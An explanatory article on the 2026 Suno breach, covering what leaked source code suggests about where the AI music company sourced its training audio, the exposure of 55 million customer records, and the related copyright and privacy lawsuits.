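# What the July 2026 Suno leak revealed about its training data

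## Suno, the breach and the files shown to reporters

Suno, a company based in Cambridge, Massachusetts, makes an AI that generates complete songs, including vocals, from text prompts. Users can specify a genre, mood or topic and supply lyrics if they want to. The service launched in 2023. CPO Magazine's *AI Music Generating Platform Suno Data Breach Affects over 55 Million People* reports that more than 100 million people have used it, two million pay for it, and subscription revenue exceeds $300 million a year. Investors put more than $400 million into the company in June 2026. MusicRadar's *Suno scraped millions of songs from YouTube, Deezer and stock music libraries* gives the valuation for that investment as $5.4 billion.

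On 15 July 2026 the news site 404 Media reported that a hacker had broken into Suno and shared some of its source code. The code appears to date from 2023 and 2024. In it, Suno's programmers listed where they collected music, including YouTube Music, the streaming service Deezer and the lyrics site Genius, and how much they took from each. AI companies rarely make such details public, and Suno had not done so in two years of litigation over its training data (the recordings, lyrics and descriptions from which its models learn).

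### How a song generator learns

A song generator starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers that produce only noise. Training sets those numbers using examples. Each example is a recording paired with its title, genre, tags and lyrics, and perhaps a sentence about how it sounds. Such information about a recording is called metadata.

In one common design, a separate program converts the recording into tokens, numbered units that each represent a brief slice of sound. At 50 tokens a second, a three-minute song becomes a string of 9,000 numbers. The model receives the text and the start of the string, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then checks which token actually comes next in the recording. If the model gave that token a probability of 2 percent, the program changes the adjustable numbers so that the probability would be slightly higher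 next time. It then moves on to the next position, and later to the next song. After millions of songs, the model has learned many patterns that recordings share, such as how a snare drum decays, how a singer breathes between lines, and where a chorus tends to arrive.

Because the recordings are paired with words during training, the model also learns which sounds go with "bossa nova" or "angry". It generates a new song the same way, but without a recording to check against. The user supplies the words, the model chooses tokens one after another, and the converter turns the tokens back into audio. Other designs start with random noise and learn to clean it up in stages, but they also need recordings matched with words.

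Suno has described its training in roughly these terms, though without the engineering details. Cyber Daily's *Suno data breach affecting 55m users* (2026) quotes a court filing in which the company wrote that it built its program by showing it "tens of millions of instances of different kinds of recordings" and combined the music files with "similarly available text descriptions".

A company in Suno's position needs an enormous quantity of audio and words to go with it, so a site full of lyrics can matter as much as a music library. It also has to hold a copy of every recording before training can begin. The record companies' lawsuit treats how Suno got those copies separately from what the model later does with them.

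### What was public before July 2026

The three largest record companies, Universal Music Group, Sony Music Entertainment and Warner Music Group, sued Suno and its competitor Udio on 24 June 2024, according to Manatt's *Major Labels File Suit Against AI Music Start-Ups for Unlicensed Training*. Their trade body, the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), coordinated the case. The labels had no list of the music Suno had used. 404 Media's *Listen to the AI-Generated Ripoff Songs That Got Udio and Suno Sued* reports their complaint that neither company would say what music it had trained on, although both had told the labels before the suit that the training was fair use, the US copyright rule that permits some unlicensed copying. The labels also sued "John Does", people they could not yet name, for helping the companies scrape websites, which means collecting material from them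 automatically and in bulk.

Dynamoi's *AI Music Copyright Cases Timeline* dates Suno's answer to 1 August 2024. In it, Suno conceded to the court that it had trained on "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" that anyone could reach on "the open internet". The company put the total at tens of millions of recordings and said it had collected them while "abiding by paywalls, password protections, and the like". The headline of 404 Media's story about the filing, as listed on the site's *Suno* topic page, shortens the first phrase to "Essentially All Music Files on the Internet", inside quotation marks, which drops both the test of quality and the limit to openly accessible files.

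The company's chief executive and co-founder, Mikey Shulman, defended the practice in a blog post the same year. According to MusicRadar, he argued that "learning is not infringing" and compared the practice to a child learning to write rock songs by listening to a lot of rock music. The analogy addresses learning from music, but it doesn't explain how Suno assembled a private archive of tens of millions of recordings, which a child listening to the radio doesn't need.

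By the summer of 2026, it was no surprise that Suno had trained on commercial music without a licence. In September 2025 the labels had amended their complaint to accuse Suno of "stream ripping" from YouTube, which means saving permanent copies of audio that the site offers only for streaming, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno scraped YouTube, Deezer to train AI, hacked code reveals*. In May 2026 Universal and Sony said they had identified 61,026 of their recordings in Suno's training data by audio fingerprinting, which recognises a recording by matching a compact summary of its sound against a catalogue. Warner was no longer a plaintiff, having settled in November 2025 in exchange for a licensing partnership. The labels have since brought a second suit over more than 60,000 recordings, which Suno asked the court on 30 October to put on hold, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks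 the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026).

In its 2024 statement, Suno did not name any websites, say how much data came from any single source, or explain how it downloaded the data. "The open internet" might mean a few large platforms or a million small pages. Internal code could provide the missing details.

### The breach

The hacker, who uses the name ellie.191, told 404 Media that they got in through a single Suno employee and malicious software called Shai-Hulud. *Suno Data Breach Investigation*, a notice from the law firm Chimicles Schwartz Kriner & Donaldson-Smith seeking affected customers, describes Shai-Hulud as an npm supply-chain worm. Npm is a public registry of packages, which are ready-made pieces of JavaScript code that programmers build into their own software. A supply-chain attack plants hostile code in such a package, so that victims install it themselves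 in the course of ordinary work.

A worm is malicious software that spreads without further help from its maker. When a programmer installed an infected package, the hidden code searched the machine for login credentials and sent them out. If it found credentials for publishing on npm, it used them to publish infected versions of that programmer's own packages, which other programmers then installed. Each victim who maintained popular packages exposed many others, including people at companies the attackers had never targeted.

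The credentials that mattered at Suno were logins for GitHub, where companies store their source code, and for cloud services, where they typically keep their databases. CyberInsider's *Data breach at AI music service Suno exposed 55 million accounts* reports that the hacker claimed access to source code repositories, internal datasets and customer records, which fits those two kinds of login. The hacker is the only source for how the break-in happened. Suno's statement to the press, which Cyber Daily quotes at length, doesn't explain how the intruder got in or contradict the hacker's account.

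Suno noticed the intrusion in November 2025 but did not announce it publicly. Its spokesperson later called it "a limited security incident that was quickly contained" and said the company investigated at once. The incident stayed out of the news for about eight months, until the hacker contacted 404 Media and the site published *Hack Reveals Suno AI Music Generator Scraped YouTube, Deezer, and Genius*.

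### The customer records

404 Media first reported that the breach affected hundreds of thousands of customers. Five days later, on 20 July, Have I Been Pwned, a service that lets people check whether their details are in stolen datasets, added a copy of the Suno customer data to its database. Its entry, *Suno Data Breach* (2026), lists 55.3 million email addresses. It also lists phone numbers, for customers who had signed up with one, and tens of thousands of purchase records from the payment company Stripe. These records contain names, postal addresses, the amounts paid, and the type, expiry date and last four digits of the payment card.

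The exact count was 55,282,226 addresses, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Five things to know about Suno's data breach*, and about 24 percent of them had appeared in earlier breaches of other companies. The other 42 million or so were not in the service's records of earlier breaches. Suno has two million paying subscribers, so most of the addresses must belong to people who tried the product for free. The data seem not to include passwords, and CyberInsider found no sign of them. SecurityWeek's *Suno, Paidwork Data Breaches Affect Tens of Millions of Accounts* mentions stolen passwords, but in a single list that covers both Suno and an unrelated company.

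Suno told none of these people. Its spokesperson said the company had considered the matter in November and concluded, from "the limited nature of the customer information believed to be involved", that privacy law did not require individual notices. That wording fits two explanations, neither of which reflects well on the company. Suno may have thought in November that the hacker had taken far fewer than 55 million addresses, in which case its investigation missed most of the loss. Or it may have known the number and judged that the loss of email addresses did not require notice.

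Complete Music Update's *Two class action lawsuits filed over Suno’s big data breach* (2026) cites guidance from the law firm Ropes & Gray that all 50 US states require companies to notify people after a breach, but only for certain categories of personal information, which differ from state to state. Whether an email address or a name with the last four digits of a card qualifies depends on where the customer lives. Under European and British rules, a company has to inform the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of a breach. Suno's spokesperson spoke only about notices to individuals and did not say whether the company had informed any authority.

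After the larger figure came out, another Suno spokesperson, Rachel Racusen, confirmed the November incident to the news site TechCrunch and did not dispute the number of users, according to *Suno Confirms Breach That Reportedly Impacted 55.3 Million Users* (Varvaris, 2026). Teiss' *Suno data breach exposed personal information of more than 55 million users* reported that Shulman did not answer TechCrunch's questions and that Suno had still posted nothing about the breach on its own channels.

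Two customers, Frank Rugnetta and Alec Pilavian, then sued Suno in Massachusetts, each hoping to represent every affected user in the United States. They allege negligence, breach of an implied contract and of the duty of good faith that comes with it, and unjust enrichment. Pilavian, who filed on 24 July, accuses Suno of "cheap, ineffective security measures" and wants the court to order at least ten years of credit monitoring for the people affected.

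Suno told 404 Media in July that it had verified that "no sensitive personal information was compromised". But in its reply to that suit, as quoted by Music Business Worldwide, the company said the incident involved old source code and "a limited amount of information associated with certain users", and that it had hired an outside security expert to audit its initial findings. No regulator appears to have announced any action over the breach, and neither suit appears to have produced a ruling.

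### How far the leaked code can be trusted

404 Media received source code and the comments in it, which are notes that programmers leave for colleagues and the computer ignores. Most of the figures that made the news come from these comments. One lists the datasets, or named collections of files, that a program will use, and adds that "non-music will be filtered out". Others give the hours of audio in each dataset. A file called "youtube_music" gave a count of just over two million clips when someone last updated it.

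These notes are good evidence in that Suno's engineers wrote them for each other, before anyone expected outsiders to read them, and had no reason to exaggerate or conceal anything. But a comment records only what its writer believed or planned that day. "Will be filtered out" describes a plan, a count may be months out of date, and a programmer may list a dataset that the company later dropped. An invoice or a server log would be stronger evidence.

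404 Media was mostly careful in describing the files. It wrote that the code "appears to be" from 2023 and 2024, and that the files show the scope of "at least some" of the scraping. It said the code "suggested" that Suno used a company called Bright Data to route its YouTube downloads. As Music Business Worldwide notes, it also said the files left it unclear how Suno had taken material from the other platforms. Its firmest claim is that the data confirm the RIAA's accusation that Suno ripped material from YouTube. Suno's 2026 admissions in court also bear on that claim, so it does not depend on the hacker.

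Other outlets based their stories on 404 Media's text and dropped some of its caution. Slashdot's *Hack Reveals Suno AI Music Generator Scraped YouTube, Deezer, and Genius* has the fullest extracts from the later part of 404 Media's report, which can be compared with the other coverage. 404 Media wrote that Suno had "identified" 420,000 podcasts and "sought to download" about a million hours of them, but Cyber Daily reported that Suno had scraped 420,000 podcasts. 404 Media also wrote that some of the code appeared to look for vocals by searching YouTube for a cappella versions of songs. MusicRadar took the data to suggest that Suno had trained its vocal models on those versions, which is a reasonable guess about the purpose of the search.

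The repetition also makes the story look better corroborated than it is. Music Business Worldwide, MusicRadar, Cyber Daily, CyberInsider and Varvaris all repeat 404 Media's figures or its list of sources. None reports having seen the code or points to a public copy of it. Teiss writes that the stolen data had "appeared online" before the report, but does not say where. The customer data, which Have I Been Pwned holds, is the only part that a second organisation is known to have examined, and it contains nothing about training.

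The evidence was also selected twice, first by the hacker, who chose what to pass on, and then by 404 Media, which chose what to quote. The hacker gave the reporters only a sample of the customer records, and the first published estimate of the damage was too low by a factor of more than fifty. The code that 404 Media saw may likewise be a fraction of what the hacker took, or of what Suno had, so a dataset missing from the quoted comments may still have existed. GitHub normally keeps a history of who changed each file and when, which would settle the age of the code, but 404 Media says only that the code "appears to be from 2023 and 2024".

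The hacker, ellie.191, claimed no particular motive and told the reporters, "I like to hack anything and everything." No one can check this claim, and it does not help much in judging whether the files are genuine, because a hacker with a grudge against AI music could have passed on real code, and one without a grudge could have altered it for fun.

Other evidence indicates that the code is real. 404 Media contacted people in the customer sample, and some confirmed that they had signed up to Suno with their phone numbers, which shows that the hacker had been inside Suno's systems or had dealt with someone who had. The code is also consistent with what Suno told the court in 2024. The best evidence is Suno's own reply. Its spokesperson said that the incident had "primarily involved outdated source code that is no longer in use at Suno", and so accepted that the code was once Suno's. In none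 of its quoted statements has Suno called the files fake or altered, or disputed any of the figures, although it had good reason to do so if it could, with billions of dollars in possible damages at stake in the labels' case. Suno has not confirmed every line of the code, however, because the spokesperson was describing what the hacker took in general and did not address the passages that 404 Media quoted.

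Calling the code "outdated" also helps Suno less than it might seem to. A script for downloading a music library is out of date as soon as the download ends, but the recordings stay on the company's disks and remain available for training. Suno said that the code is no longer in use, but not that it had deleted the recordings or trained its current models on different ones. Because Suno used the word "primarily", the stolen files may also include newer code.

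The rest of the company's answer restated its position in court. The spokesperson said Suno's models had learned from "publicly available music files and related metadata" on other companies' websites, and that Suno had filed the training data disclosure required by California law. This statement neither confirms nor denies the use of any website that 404 Media named. "Publicly available" is an awkward description of at least two of them, because Deezer and the stock music library Pond5 both charge for access, as Music Business Worldwide points out.

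*Suno Hack and Audio Scraping*, a blog post that reproduces part of the 404 Media report, includes a statement from Suno's spokesperson that the company deliberately keeps artists' names out of the metadata categories it trains on, so that its models make new songs instead of imitations. The spokesperson also said that filters stop users from prompting with the name of an artist, song or album, and from uploading lyrics or recordings that match existing works. The claim about artists' names concerns how Suno labelled its recordings, and the filters act on what users type and upload, so neither bears on where the recordings came from.

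## The sources and datasets named in the leaked code

Comments in one file of the leaked code give the hours of audio in nine datasets, and 404 Media quoted all nine figures. The table lists the datasets by size, with the platform that each name points to. 404 Media read most of the names the same way, though its list of platforms leaves out MuseScore.

| Dataset | Hours of audio | Likely platform | What the platform offers |
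|---|---|---|---|
| ytm_tagged | 152,162 | YouTube Music | Streaming, free or paid |
| youtube_music | 113,879 | YouTube Music | Streaming, free or paid |
| pond5_music | 62,117 | Pond5 | Stock music for films and advertising |
| imslp | 19,514 | International Music Score Library Project | Classical scores and recordings |
| genius_hq | 17,615 | Genius | Song lyrics with readers' notes |
| deezer | 12,287 | Deezer | Streaming, mainly by subscription |
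| jamendo | 3,726 | Jamendo | Music by independent artists |
| freesound | 410 | Freesound | Sound effects and short recordings |
| musescore_lyrics | 103 | MuseScore | Sheet music that users write and share |

The separate file "youtube_music" gave an exact count of 2,013,545 clips. Dividing the 113,879 hours in the table by that count gives an average close to the length of an ordinary pop song, so "clip" probably means a whole track here.

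The comment listing the datasets that one program would use has only seven of the nine names. It omits Pond5 and MuseScore, and has "imp" where the table has "imslp". Suno may have added those two later, or kept them for a different purpose. The table therefore shows what Suno had collected by some point in 2023 or 2024, and any one model may have been trained on only part of that data.

### YouTube Music

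YouTube Music, Google's music streaming service, offers official releases from record companies alongside live recordings, covers and remixes that users have uploaded to YouTube. Anyone can listen for free with advertisements, and subscribers can also save songs for offline listening inside the app. YouTube's terms don't allow free listeners or subscribers to download separate copies of its files without permission. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge clears UMG and Sony to accuse Suno of pirating YouTube*, Suno's lawyers argued in October 2025 that YouTube videos are freely accessible to anyone.

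The platform appeals to a company building a song generator because it has chart hits, regional styles and decades of older recordings in one place, with titles and artists' names attached. A general-purpose song generator has to imitate the music people listen to, and the platform covers far more of that music than any other source in the table.

It is less clear why Suno kept two datasets from the same place. "Ytm" is almost certainly short for YouTube Music, and "tagged" suggests that the recordings came with labels such as genre or mood, while those in youtube_music perhaps had only titles. The two datasets could also come from different searches, one of the main YouTube site and one of the music service. Or ytm_tagged could be a later, larger version of youtube_music, in which case many songs are in both and the hours overlap.

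The list of seven datasets is slight evidence against an overlap, because it includes both names. If the two shared many songs, a program using both would receive those songs twice. But programmers often merge collections first and remove duplicates afterwards. Music Business Worldwide treats the datasets as separate, describing the tagged material as "a further" 152,162 hours. The comments that 404 Media quoted don't indicate whether the datasets overlapped.

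### Audio from sites for lyrics and sheet music

Genius is a website where users write out song lyrics and explain them line by line. It hosts no recordings, yet the genius_hq dataset held 17,615 hours of audio, more than the dataset named after Deezer. Music Business Worldwide and MusicRadar both note that Apple Music subscribers can play songs through Genius pages. Suno could in principle have captured audio from that player, either full songs through a subscriber's account or the short samples the player also offers.

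A simpler explanation is that Suno took the lyrics from Genius and the audio from somewhere else. Many song pages on Genius link to the song's YouTube video, so a program that copied the lyrics would also have found links to matching recordings. The dataset would then be named for the source of its text. This is a guess, but it fits what a singing model needs. If it is right, it matters for the labels' case, because a third dataset would consist partly or wholly of YouTube audio, besides the two with YouTube in their names. The "hq" presumably means high quality, which could describe the audio, the transcriptions or the match between them.

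A model trained on enough lyrics matched with recordings can learn how singers stretch a vowel over several notes or squeeze extra syllables into a line. Genius transcriptions also label the verses, choruses and bridges, and Suno's users can add similar labels to the lyrics they submit. Training on thousands of labeled songs can teach a model that a chorus usually sounds bigger than the verse before it. Songwriters and music publishers hold most of the rights to lyrics, so a dataset like this affects people who have no stake in the recordings.

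MuseScore is a program for writing sheet music, with a website where users share their scores. Viewing scores on the site is generally free, but downloading many of them requires a subscription. A MuseScore file with lyrics attaches each syllable to a note of known pitch and length, and the program can play the score with synthetic instruments. The 103 hours in musescore_lyrics may be this kind of playback. It would not sound like a finished record, but it would give a model exact timing for words and notes, which ordinary recordings don't include. The link to MuseScore and the possibility of playback are both inferred from the dataset's name, since 404 Media published nothing else about it.

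The International Music Score Library Project (IMSLP) is mainly a library of sheet music, most of it old enough to be out of copyright. It also hosts recordings, which explains why it supplied more hours than Genius or Deezer. Beethoven's symphonies are free for anyone to use, but a modern orchestra's recording of one can have its own copyright, and the terms depend on who made it and what licence they chose. The collection gives a model long pieces, orchestral and chamber music, and reliable information about the composer and the instruments, all of which are harder to get from a pop catalogue.

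### Freesound and Pond5

Freesound is a collection of short recordings, such as rainfall, slamming doors, drum hits and single synthesiser notes, run by the Music Technology Group (MTG) at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona. Contributors choose among several Creative Commons licences, which are standard public permissions to reuse a work. Some of these licences exclude commercial use. Visitors can play previews without logging in, but need a free account to download the original files.

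Researchers have already built labelled collections from Freesound. *Codec-SUPERB @ SLT 2024* (2024) describes one called FSD50K, which has 51,197 clips in 200 categories of sound. *High Fidelity Neural Audio Compression* (2022), a paper from Meta, gives FSD50K's length as 108 hours. Suno's 410 hours must therefore include other material, unless the same clips appear several times. Isolated sounds can teach a model what a single instrument or a crowd sounds like on its own. But much of Freesound isn't music, and the comment listing it also includes a plan to filter out non-music, so less than 410 hours may have reached a music model.

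Pond5 was a far larger source. It is a stock library owned by the image company Shutterstock, and it licenses music for videos, games and advertisements. It says it has 2.5 million music tracks. According to Music Business Worldwide, 404 Media concluded from the 62,117 hours that Suno had taken a substantial portion of those tracks.

Stock music is well suited to training because sellers write descriptions of it that customers can search. A customer might look for an uplifting acoustic track with handclaps, and a Suno user might type much the same request. The recordings are professionally made and often instrumental, so a model can learn from them how an arrangement sounds without a singer. A company that used them without permission would get both the music and the descriptions for free.

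### Deezer

Deezer is a French streaming service whose paying subscribers can choose any available song, save it for offline listening in the app and hear it in better quality than free users. In countries where Deezer has a free tier, registered users can play full songs, with advertisements and limits on choosing or skipping tracks. Deezer also has a programming interface, which lets developers' software request information about a song and, for many songs, a link to a 30-second preview that plays without a login.

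Music Business Worldwide's statement that Deezer requires payment for access is therefore too broad. Unrestricted listening requires payment, but registered users can play some full songs for free, and anyone can play the previews.

The reported files do not show which of these routes Suno used, if it used any of them. The 12,287 hours could be nearly 1.5 million previews or around 210,000 full songs. A file count would help distinguish the two, and there is one for youtube_music, but 404 Media quoted none for Deezer. A model can learn what a style sounds like from a 30-second preview, but not how a song develops from its opening verse to its last chorus. Suno may also have used Deezer for its catalogue information and got the audio elsewhere, as it may have done with Genius.

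Deezer does not appear to have commented publicly on the leak. Six days after the 404 Media report, it published *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), which said that about 90,000 AI-generated tracks a day were arriving at the peak in June, more than half of all new uploads. Deezer announced that it would remove AI tracks used for streaming fraud and those that nobody had streamed for at least six months.

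In *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music*, from April 2026, Deezer said it was committed to protecting artists' rights and called itself the only streaming platform to have signed a global statement on AI training. In the same release, it listed Suno among the generators whose songs its software can detect. Deezer now screens such songs out of its recommendations, though some of the recordings used to train Suno may have come from Deezer.

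Deezer's silence on the leak is unsurprising, because record companies and artists own most of the recordings it streams and would usually be the ones with a claim for copying them. Deezer might have its own complaint if Suno broke its terms or misused an account, but the published files don't establish either. Music Business Worldwide and MusicRadar also quote no response from YouTube, Genius or Pond5 in their reports on the leak.

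### Suno's statement about paywalls

In its 2024 court filing, quoted in 404 Media's *AI music generator Suno admits it was trained on essentially all music*, Suno wrote that it had trained on as many recordings "as can be located" but had respected paywalls and password protections. The presence of Deezer and Pond5 in the leaked code may contradict that, depending on what each company charges for.

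Pond5 sells licences to use music tracks. Customers can listen to previews before they buy, so someone could copy a preview without a licence and perhaps without bypassing a paywall. But stock libraries often put a spoken watermark over previews, and 62,117 hours of music with a voice repeating a company's name would be poor training data for a song generator. If Suno had clean copies, it must have bought them, removed the watermarks or found a source without any. The reported comments do not describe the files' condition.

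Deezer charges for listening itself. Its 30-second previews are outside the paywall, so Suno's statement holds if the dataset consists of previews or if the audio came from another site. Full songs from Deezer's own service could conflict with the statement, because they normally require at least a free account. Suno could argue that registering and logging in respects the password protection, but it has also said that it does not do this, at least for some of its models.

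That promise is in Suno's *CA AB 2013 Disclosure (Text to Speech)*, one of the training data disclosures that California law requires. It covers models that produce speech, such as Bark, which Suno released in 2023. In it, Suno says it obeys all paywalls and "does not create login credentials for the purpose of obtaining training data" from sites that require them. The login clause rules out opening an account to collect data, but not using one that an employee already had.

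The company's main disclosure, which covers its music models, currently makes no such promise. Suno's *CA AB 2013 Disclosure* lists over 100 million music files and attributes the training data mainly to users' own content, records of their activity and material licensed from partners. It mentions publicly available files only as instrument samples for certain features. It does not state whether Suno kept out of paid music services in 2023.

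Based on the published evidence, Suno's statement about paywalls could be true for both Deezer and Pond5. Suno could do a lot to settle the matter by saying how long the Deezer files are and where it obtained the Pond5 files. Its reply to 404 Media did not address either company.

### Jamendo's dataset and its lawsuit

Jamendo, a music platform based in Luxembourg, was already suing Suno when the leak came out. Independent musicians upload their work to its site, where people can listen free for personal use. Jamendo also sells licences for commercial use, and the artist receives up to 60 percent of the price. The company says it has more than 500,000 tracks.

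Jamendo and MTG, the group that runs Freesound, made the MTG-Jamendo Dataset for research around 2019. MTG lists 55,701 tracks longer than 30 seconds, of which 55,609 remain after it filters out rarely used tags. The dataset uses 195 tags for genre, instrument, and mood or theme. MTG supplies a script that downloads all 508 gigabytes of full-quality audio, so nobody has to scrape Jamendo's website. The accompanying notice limits the dataset to non-commercial research and academic use, and any other use requires written permission from Jamendo.

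*Music Classification* (2021), a guide for researchers, recommends the dataset for its full-length tracks and realistic tags but warns that its mix of genres is unusual. The largest genres are electronic, with 16,480 tracks, and soundtrack, with about 8,000. For Suno, the dataset would have been a small but well-labelled addition to the more familiar pop and rock on YouTube.

Suno's "jamendo" was likely this dataset, judging by the hours listed in the leaked code. *A Survey of Foundation Models for Music Understanding* (2024) and *Where Flow Matching Leaks* (2026) both give its length as about 3,777 hours. The leaked figure is 3,726, which is 1.4 percent lower. *HILCodec* (2024), a paper on audio compression, also lists slightly less than the published total, with 3,730 hours of music from Jamendo in its training data. Totals can differ when teams discard damaged files or set tracks aside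 for testing.

If Suno had copied Jamendo's whole website instead, the total should have been much larger. At the research dataset's average track length, 500,000 tracks would last about 34,000 hours. Suno could have taken a different selection with almost exactly the same total length, but that would be quite a coincidence.

Even so, a matching total doesn't identify any individual track. A list of file names from Suno's servers would be much better evidence, because MTG publishes an ID number for every track in the collection. The total also doesn't show whether Suno trained a commercial product on the music or only experimented with it. The licensing is more complicated than Jamendo's notice suggests. MTG releases the tags and other metadata under a non-commercial Creative Commons licence, but each audio file has a separate licence from its artist, and some Creative Commons licences allow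 commercial use.

Jamendo sued Suno on 29 June 2026, sixteen days before the leak, in the Massachusetts court that is hearing the labels' case. *Complaint for Copyright Infringement, Violation of License Agreement, Breach of Contract* (2026) claims copyright in the selection and labelling of the dataset, which Jamendo had registered in the United States less than two weeks earlier. It makes a separate copyright claim for individual tracks that Jamendo alone may license for commercial use. It also alleges that Suno broke the dataset's licence and the terms of Jamendo's website, which prohibit commercial data mining and machine learning. Jamendo sought at least €17.8 million, according to Music Business Worldwide.

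Jamendo says it had already approached Suno about a licence in early 2025 and got no answer, then sent an invoice on 29 September. By its account, Suno confirmed receipt within days but never paid. Llama Group's pre-suit statement, *Jamendo Reaffirms Commitment to Legal Action Over Unauthorized Use of Its Music*, quotes chief executive Alexandre Saboundjian as saying the catalogue was "not free for exploitation by commercial entities building AI models without permission or compensation".

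Unlike the leaked code, the complaint relies mainly on a table that may describe Meta's training data rather than Suno's. Jamendo says the table appeared online around the time of Bark's release and listed 919 hours of Jamendo audio among the model's training data, along with the datasets Common Voice, AudioSet and FSD50K. But the Meta paper, *High Fidelity Neural Audio Compression*, has a table with the same 919 hours and the same three datasets. That table describes the training of EnCodec, Meta's program for compressing audio, which Bark uses to convert between sound and tokens.

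In another passage, Jamendo accuses Suno of using its tracks to develop Fugatto and Audio Flamingo, which are Nvidia's models. Music Business Worldwide's *Nvidia hit with US copyright suit claiming it trained AI models* reports that Jamendo had sued Nvidia over them a week earlier. Jamendo seems to have copied the names from that complaint.

The leaked figure comes from Suno's own code and is four times the figure Jamendo relied on. It would support the claims about the research dataset more than the claim about the website's terms, because a company that downloaded MTG's archive would not have needed to collect the same songs from Jamendo's site.

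Jamendo amended its complaint in late July, after the leak, but withdrew the case on 13 August. Music Business Worldwide's *Jamendo drops its copyright infringement lawsuit against Suno* reports that the notice gave no reason and did not mention a settlement. Suno had not yet filed an answer, and the court had not ruled on the allegations. Jamendo can bring the same claims again, and it did not withdraw its suit against Nvidia over the same dataset.

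## How recordings were downloaded from YouTube

Of the platforms named in the leaked code, YouTube appears to be the only one for which Suno has told a court how it got the audio. Suno used YT-DLP, a free program that downloads sound and video from YouTube and many other sites. The leaked code also uses a commercial service that makes bulk downloads look as if they come from many separate visitors.

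### What happens when a video plays

Every YouTube video has two addresses, according to UMG Recordings, Capitol Records and Sony Music Entertainment's *First Amended Complaint* (2026). The page address, which appears in the browser and which people share, leads to a web page with a title, description and player. The file address leads to the recording itself, and viewers never see it.

When someone opens a video's page, YouTube sends the browser a list of the video's versions, along with the player, a small program. The sound usually has its own file, so software can download a song without the video. Each file's address contains a string of characters that Google's server checks before sending the file. For many music videos, YouTube scrambles that string, and the player has to unscramble it.

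Suppose the server expects K7QM2X and the page contains X2MQ7KZZ. The player's code might drop the last two characters and reverse the rest to get the right string. Real strings are much longer. The player then requests the file, the server sends it in short pieces, and the browser plays each piece and soon discards it.

YouTube changes the instructions every so often, which is why it is called a "rolling cipher". After a change, a program that still follows the old instructions produces the wrong string, and the server refuses its request. Ordinary viewers don't notice, because their browsers receive the new player automatically.

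The cipher that the labels call encryption scrambles part of the address, not the recording. Once the server accepts a request, it sends an audio file that other software can also play. YouTube also has to give every visitor's browser the means to unscramble the address, because videos won't play without it. The protection therefore depends on outside programs failing to keep up with changes to the player, not on a secret key that only paying customers hold.

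Suno and the labels disagree about whether such a measure controls access to a recording or only controls copying, which affects whether bypassing it is unlawful. Independent artists have made the same allegation about the cipher in a separate suit, and Loeb & Loeb's *Justice v. Suno, Inc* (2026) reports that the court let their claim go forward.

Podcasts generally have no such barrier. A podcast's RSS feed, the public list of episodes that podcast apps read, includes the address of each audio file. Suno would have needed only the feeds and an ordinary download program to get the podcasts it sought.

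### YT-DLP and what Suno has admitted

A program that follows the same steps as the player can request the same file. YT-DLP reads the page, works out the file address using the instructions in YouTube's current player, and saves the whole recording to disk. It is based on an older program, youtube-dl, which the court papers call YT-DL. Volunteers maintain YT-DLP and update it when changes at YouTube break it.

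The program can also save a video's title and description. The labels say that the descriptions on their official uploads name the record company and the copyright owner, next to the ℗ symbol for a protected recording. If Suno kept those descriptions, it had the names of the owners of many of the songs. Neither its answer to the complaint nor the published comments from the code shows whether it kept them.

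In that answer, filed on 1 September 2026, Suno (2026) admitted that audio for its training data "was obtained from YouTube" with YT-DLP. The sentence leaves out who did the downloading, but Suno states five more times in the document that it "obtained audio data from YouTube", so it is not blaming an outside supplier.

The labels allege that Suno used YT-DL and YT-DLP "to circumvent YouTube's encryption". Suno did not admit to bypassing the cipher. It replied that it lacked the knowledge to confirm the rest of the labels' paragraph, and denied it on that basis. It also said it did not know what YouTube intended "in designing any particular technology".

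Suno could plausibly not know what YouTube intended, but it is harder to believe that a software company that used YT-DLP does not know how the program finds a file, because its code is public. Suno may instead regard "circumvent" as a legal conclusion, and it said elsewhere in the same reply that it did not have to respond to legal conclusions.

Suno repeated the admission on 20 October in its answer to the labels' second suit. PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit, over 60,202 more recordings* (2026) reports that the company again named YT-DLP and denied that obtaining the audio this way was unlawful. Suno also said it did not know whether the labels owned the 60,202 recordings in the suit.

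Suno told the labels in May 2025 that it had downloaded audio files from YouTube with open-source tools such as YT-DL and YT-DLP, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno admits it obtained YouTube audio to train its AI*, which cites an order by Judge F. Dennis Saylor IV. That was six months before Suno noticed the breach and fourteen months before 404 Media's story, so the evidence of the downloads does not depend on the hacker.

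The labels' complaint cites Suno's response to an interrogatory as its source on the two tools. An interrogatory is a written question that the other side in a lawsuit must answer under oath. Suno responded during discovery, when the parties exchange evidence.

In its September answer, Suno named only YT-DLP, although its earlier disclosure covered both programs. The programs do much the same job, so the discrepancy probably matters little.

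Saylor's order did not decide whether Suno used the tools to scrape copyrighted recordings and then trained on them. The passage in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Saylor Grants 1st Motion to Amend Complaint in UMG v Suno* (2026) states both as fact, but Saylor was summarising the labels' allegations there and citing the paragraphs of their complaint, so the passage is weaker evidence than its wording suggests.

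Udio, Suno's competitor, faces a similar claim from Sony. Udio argued that the claim should fail because YouTube's system only prevents copying. Bloomberg Law's *Sony Copyright Suit Survives AI Music Generator’s Dismissal Bid* (2026) reports that Judge Alvin Hellerstein rejected the argument on 15 April. Udio did not admit Sony's allegations by making this argument, because a judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes for the moment that the allegations are true.

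Udio filed its answer to Sony two weeks later, on 29 April. Music Business Worldwide found that Udio's answer used the same wording on fair use as Suno's and that the same law firm, Latham & Watkins, had worked on both. The publication's comparison does not cover what Udio said about YouTube.

### Proxies and Bright Data

Anyone can download a song with YT-DLP, but downloading millions is harder because YouTube can see the IP address each request comes from. An IP address is the number a website uses to send its reply to the right internet connection. At one song a minute, day and night, downloading the two million clips in youtube_music through a single address would take nearly four years.

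Downloading faster would make the IP address stand out, since a person takes about three minutes to listen to a song. Websites can respond to unusual traffic by slowing it down, blocking the address or showing a CAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from programs.

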